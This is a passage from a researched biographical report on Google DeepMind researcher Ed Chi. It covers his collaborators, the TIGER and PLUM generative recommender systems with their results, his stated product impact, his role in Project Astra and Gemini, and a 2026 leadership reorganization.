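| Xuezhi Wang | Google Brain, 2022 | Shared papers only |
| Quoc Le | Discovery Loop, 2026 | Shared papers only |
| Alex Beutel | Google intern, 2015 | On Chi's list of interns, then shared papers |

Zhou and Wang may well still be at Google DeepMind, but their current posts need checking. They continued to work together, and in a 2024 paper they argued that models can often reason without any special prompt. A model's most likely answer to a question may be just a wrong number, while some of its less likely answers contain correct steps.

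Shared papers are poor evidence of who managed whom. For example, Mirac Suzgun, a Stanford student, interned at Google Brain in 2022 and was first author of a paper that tested chain-of-thought prompting on especially hard tasks, with Chi as a co-author. But Wei's CV lists Suzgun among the interns Wei mentored, so Chi was at most a more distant supervisor.

The same could be true of Wei. He may have reported to Chi, to Zhou or to someone else, and the papers and the biographies of the people involved don't show which. Zhou's case is a little stronger, because it is hard to see how Chi could have overseen reasoning research without some authority over the team that did it, but this is an inference from two people's descriptions of their own jobs.

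Of the five, only Beutel, Chi's former intern, has a documented working relationship with Chi beyond shared papers. This makes Beutel a better example than Wei of a researcher whose career Chi helped start, though from the recommendation side of Chi's work. Besides recommendation, the two wrote about fairness, meaning whether a system treats different groups of people equally well. Beutel may later have worked on safety at OpenAI, but that needs confirming.

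## Recommendation, assistants and the Gemini years

While some of Chi's colleagues worked on reasoning, others were improving the software that picks videos on YouTube. Google Research lists papers Chi co-wrote on keeping YouTube's ranking model stable during training, serving occasional visitors, and finding which habits predict that a user will return more often. Language models have since changed how such systems represent and choose videos.

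### Turning products into codes

Large recommender systems usually work in two stages. Retrieval narrows a huge catalog to a set of candidates, and ranking orders them. A typical retrieval system learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each item and for the user, then looks for items whose embeddings match the user's. It learns an item's embedding from people's clicks or purchases, so it works poorly for new items. A catalog of billions of items also needs an enormous table of embeddings.

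In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023), Rajput, Mehta and colleagues replaced each item's arbitrary ID with a short code based on its content. Their system, TIGER, starts with a product's title, price, brand and category. An existing language model turns this text into 768 numbers, another network compresses them to 32, and a procedure called residual quantization turns the 32 into three code numbers.

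This invented example uses two numbers instead of 32. Suppose (6.3, 2.8) represents a shampoo. The system has three codebooks, each a numbered list of reference points. In the first, the nearest point is number 7, at (6, 2), which leaves a remainder of (0.3, 0.8). In the second, the point nearest to that remainder is number 1, at (0.5, 1.0), which leaves (−0.2, −0.2). In the third, the point nearest to the new remainder is number 4, at (−0.2, −0.1). The shampoo's code is therefore (7, 1, 4), and the three points add up to (6.3, 2.9), close to the original.

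The first number gives a rough position and the later ones refine it, so similar products tend to have codes that start the same way. In a small version with only four possible first numbers, most of Amazon's hair products shared one of them. If two products get the same three numbers, a fourth number distinguishes them, as in (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1).

Recommendation then works much like predicting text. The system writes out a user's history as a sequence of codes, and a transformer predicts the next item's code one number at a time:

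P(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ | history) = P(c₁ | history) × P(c₂ | history, c₁) × P(c₃ | history, c₁, c₂) × P(c₄ | history, c₁, c₂, c₃).

For someone who has just bought the shampoo, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to 7 as the first number, 0.5 to 1 as the second, 0.4 to 9 as the third and 0.9 to 0 as the fourth. Multiplying these gives the product with the code (7, 1, 9, 0) a probability of about 11%. The model produces a list of suggestions by following several likely codes at once, a method called beam search.

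Rajput and colleagues tested TIGER on Amazon reviews written between 1996 and 2014. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the item a person chose next was among a system's top five or top ten suggestions.

| Product category | Best earlier method, top 5 | TIGER with random codes, top 5 | TIGER, top 5 | Best earlier method, top 10 | TIGER, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports and outdoors | 2.51 | 0.70 | 2.64 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
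| Beauty | 3.87 | 2.96 | 4.54 | 6.47 | 6.48 |
| Toys and games | 4.63 | 3.62 | 5.21 | 7.00 | 7.12 |

TIGER came first in every category, but its lead in the top ten was tiny. Its main advantage was placing the right product nearer the top of the list. This depended on codes that reflected content, since the same kind of model with random codes did worse than the best earlier methods.

Content-based codes also help with new products. The team removed 5% of the test items in the beauty category from the training data, and TIGER could still suggest them because their codes came from their descriptions. It beat a simple search for similar descriptions as long as the team let unseen items fill at least a tenth of the list. At most 1.6% of TIGER's top-ten suggestions were codes that belonged to no product, a low rate given that there were about 4.3 billion possible codes and no more than 20,000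 products in a category.

Chi is twelfth of the thirteen authors. The bibliography of *SIDScope* (2026) also lists him second to last on a companion paper about using such codes for ranking. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on these codes, uses TIGER and that YouTube ranking model as its two main cases, so other researchers evidently consider the work important.

### Gemini as a video recommender

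Amazon's product categories are very small compared with YouTube's billions of videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) described how Google made the approach work on YouTube. The researchers started from a small Gemini model that uses about 900 million of its roughly 4.2 billion parameters at a time.

Their codes combine several kinds of content, and videos that people often watch together get similar codes. The team then continued the Gemini model's pre-training, half on watch histories and half on material such as titles, descriptions and captions, so that it learned to connect codes with words. Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the next video a user clicked, favoring clicks that scored well on a hand-designed reward. PLUM now retrieves long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short-video format.

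The next table compares PLUM's suggestions with those of YouTube's best existing retrieval model. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

| Measure | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different videos that make up 95% of what users are shown | 2.60 | 13.24 |
| Click-through rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Time watched per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Share of the video watched | 1.32 | 1.03 |

PLUM suggested a much wider range of videos, and people clicked on them more often. They spent 28% less time on each long video but watched a larger share of it, so PLUM was probably suggesting shorter ones.

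In a live experiment, the team added PLUM's suggestions to YouTube's pool of candidates, while a comparison group got the same number of extra suggestions from the existing model. PLUM raised views by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, and satisfaction by 0.06% and 0.39%, respectively. The gains were small, but the existing model had been tuned for years. PLUM also took less than 55% as much computation to train, because it learned from about 250 million examples a day, while the existing model used several billion.

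Gemini's earlier language training added little once a model had gone through continued pre-training on YouTube data. The PLUM team trained four versions and measured how often the right video was in the top ten on the following day. Without the continued pre-training, a model trained from scratch scored 0.19 and one that started from Gemini scored 0.23. With it, the scores rose to 0.27 and 0.28. Language-model research seems to have contributed more through its methods, such as next-token prediction and a long general training stage.

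Making the model bigger didn't help either. A version that uses 3 billion parameters at a time failed to beat the 900-million one. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) attributes this to the raw user data, which is repetitive and reflects the flaws of the system that produced it. The PLUM team's simpler explanation is that they didn't have enough computing power to train the larger model properly. It was trained on only 57% of the data, while the smaller models went through all of it at least once. This difference in training is enough to account for the result, though the experiment can't rule out problems with the data.

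Chi is one of PLUM's 23 authors but is not among the eleven marked as core contributors. The other twelve are listed alphabetically, so his position among them does not indicate how much he contributed. He also co-authored a 2026 paper, listed in SIDScope's bibliography, on efficiently restricting such models to permitted codes. Several of PLUM's core contributors had worked on TIGER, which suggests that a stable group of specialists is pursuing this line of research.

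YouTube also uses the codes outside PLUM. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports that, in live tests, using a new version of the codes in the watch page's ranking model raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.80% on that page and 0.09% across the site.

Other companies have built similar systems. *GenRec* (2026), from Netflix, groups PLUM with models from Spotify and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It argues that writing out codes one number at a time can be too slow for a large service. Netflix's model scores a large set of candidates in a single pass. It ranks candidates, while PLUM retrieves them, so a company could use both.

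### More than 1,000 improvements

Chi's biographies summarize his recommendation work by the number of product improvements since 2013 to YouTube, News, Ads and the Google Play store. The number rose from more than 420 in the older Google Research profile to about 720 in August 2023 and more than 1,000 in the 2025 biography by Chi. The job title in the older profile dates it to April 2021 or later. The revenue figure, given as "$xxB+", presumably means tens of billions of dollars.

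These figures come from Google or Chi, and neither explains how they were calculated. An improvement could be a new model or a minor adjustment, and two teams might count the same one. The revenue could be a yearly figure or a total since 2013, and some of it might have come in without the improvements. The count also grew oddly fast, by about 280 in the two years or so after August 2023, compared with 420 over at least the first eight years. Chi's group had grown, which may explain the faster pace, but looser counting would also explain it.

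The YouTube experiments make a total in the hundreds believable, because engineers on a large service can keep finding changes that improve results by a fraction of a percent. The experiments can't support the revenue claim, since PLUM reports clicks, views and satisfaction but not revenue.

### Project Astra as a recommender

Chi has argued that the next recommender system will be an assistant. He made the case in a talk called "The Future of Discovery Assistance" at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. The fullest account is 魏's *Speech by Dr. Ed. H. (VP of Research at Google DeepMind)*, on the computer science department's website.

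Chi began by saying that a recommendation has three components, the user, the context and the item. A system that ignores all three is mass marketing, since it offers everyone the same thing. He then showed videos of Project Astra, Google DeepMind's research prototype of an assistant that sees, hears and talks in real time. In the videos, Astra recognized places and sketches and remembered where it had seen objects. Chi called this the next generation of recommendation. Such an assistant could find a nearby restaurant, check its opening hours and infer from recent searches whether the user was in the mood for its food.

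Chi expected YouTube to move the same way. It would treat each video as a reflection of the user's current state and adjust its suggestions as that state changed. Today it recommends the video a person is most likely to watch. PLUM partly adapts to the user's current state, since its input includes the current video and roughly the last 100 watches. But it still learns from clicks, and people click on many videos that don't suit their mood. The PLUM team listed as future work a model that moves freely between codes and ordinary language, which the kind of assistant Chi described would probably need.

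After the talk, students asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Chi told them to focus on building a great product and let others worry about the definition, an attitude 魏 admired. The attitude is sensible for someone improving YouTube, but a definition matters more to people who must decide when a system needs stricter oversight.

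In the 2025 biography, Chi writes that "his team demonstrated Astra universal assistant agents". The contributor list on Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page partly supports this. It includes Chi and three co-authors from the recommendation papers, Lichan Hong, Xinyang Yi and Maciej Kula, as well as Jilin Chen, Chi's former intern. But the list has hundreds of names in alphabetical order, without roles.

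Greg Wayne, a research director at Google DeepMind, has represented Project Astra more publicly than Chi. In Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra*, Wayne demonstrates the prototype and compares it to "a little parrot on your shoulder". Chi isn't mentioned there. The sources therefore support the claim that Chi and several close colleagues contributed to Astra, and perhaps had a demonstration of their own, but they don't show that Chi's team led the project or built most of it.

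Astra is still a prototype that only a limited number of testers can use, though Google has moved features such as screen sharing into Gemini Live, the Gemini app's voice mode. Google DeepMind says Astra remembers users' preferences and uses them for shopping recommendations, which fits Chi's description. Other uses, such as describing a room to a blind person, have little to do with recommendation.

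### Chi's role in the Gemini reports

Google's technical reports on its Gemini models are better evidence of Chi's position. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first models, lists Chi as "Co-Lead, Gemini App Research", alongside Cosmo Du and Heng-Tze Cheng, two LaMDA co-authors. It defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project.

This supports Chi's account of his work on Bard, but it also shows the limits of his role. The title must come from a revised version of the report, because Bard became the Gemini app only in February 2024. "Gemini App Research" probably covers the research behind Bard as well. Chi shared the post with two others, and it concerned the app. Four people, including Quoc Le, led the app's technical work overall, while Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals led the technical side of Gemini as a whole. Slav Petrov led post-training overall.

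*Gemini 2.5* (2025) also lists Chi among its contributors, who are named in random order. The project involved over 3,000 people. The list doesn't give titles for Hassabis or Dean either, so the lack of one for Chi doesn't suggest a smaller role.

### The August 2026 reorganization

Google changed the leadership above Chi on August 5, 2026. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including Gemini model development, and now reports to Pichai.

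Dean, Vinyals, Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior Google engineer, left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is an investor and will supply computing power. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Pichai's memo named only Dean and Ghemawat, even though Vinyals had co-led Gemini's technical work with Dean. Google had already lost Noam Shazeer, another Gemini leader, to OpenAI, and its next flagship model was months late.

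Neither Nolan nor Constantin mentions Chi. The change may have barely affected his place in the hierarchy, since Kavukcuoglu was probably already above him, but it removed Le, a co-author of the chain-of-thought papers and one of the Gemini app's technical leaders. Chi's website still listed him as VP of Research on August 10, but its copyright line reads 2025, so the page may be out of date and his current post needs confirming.
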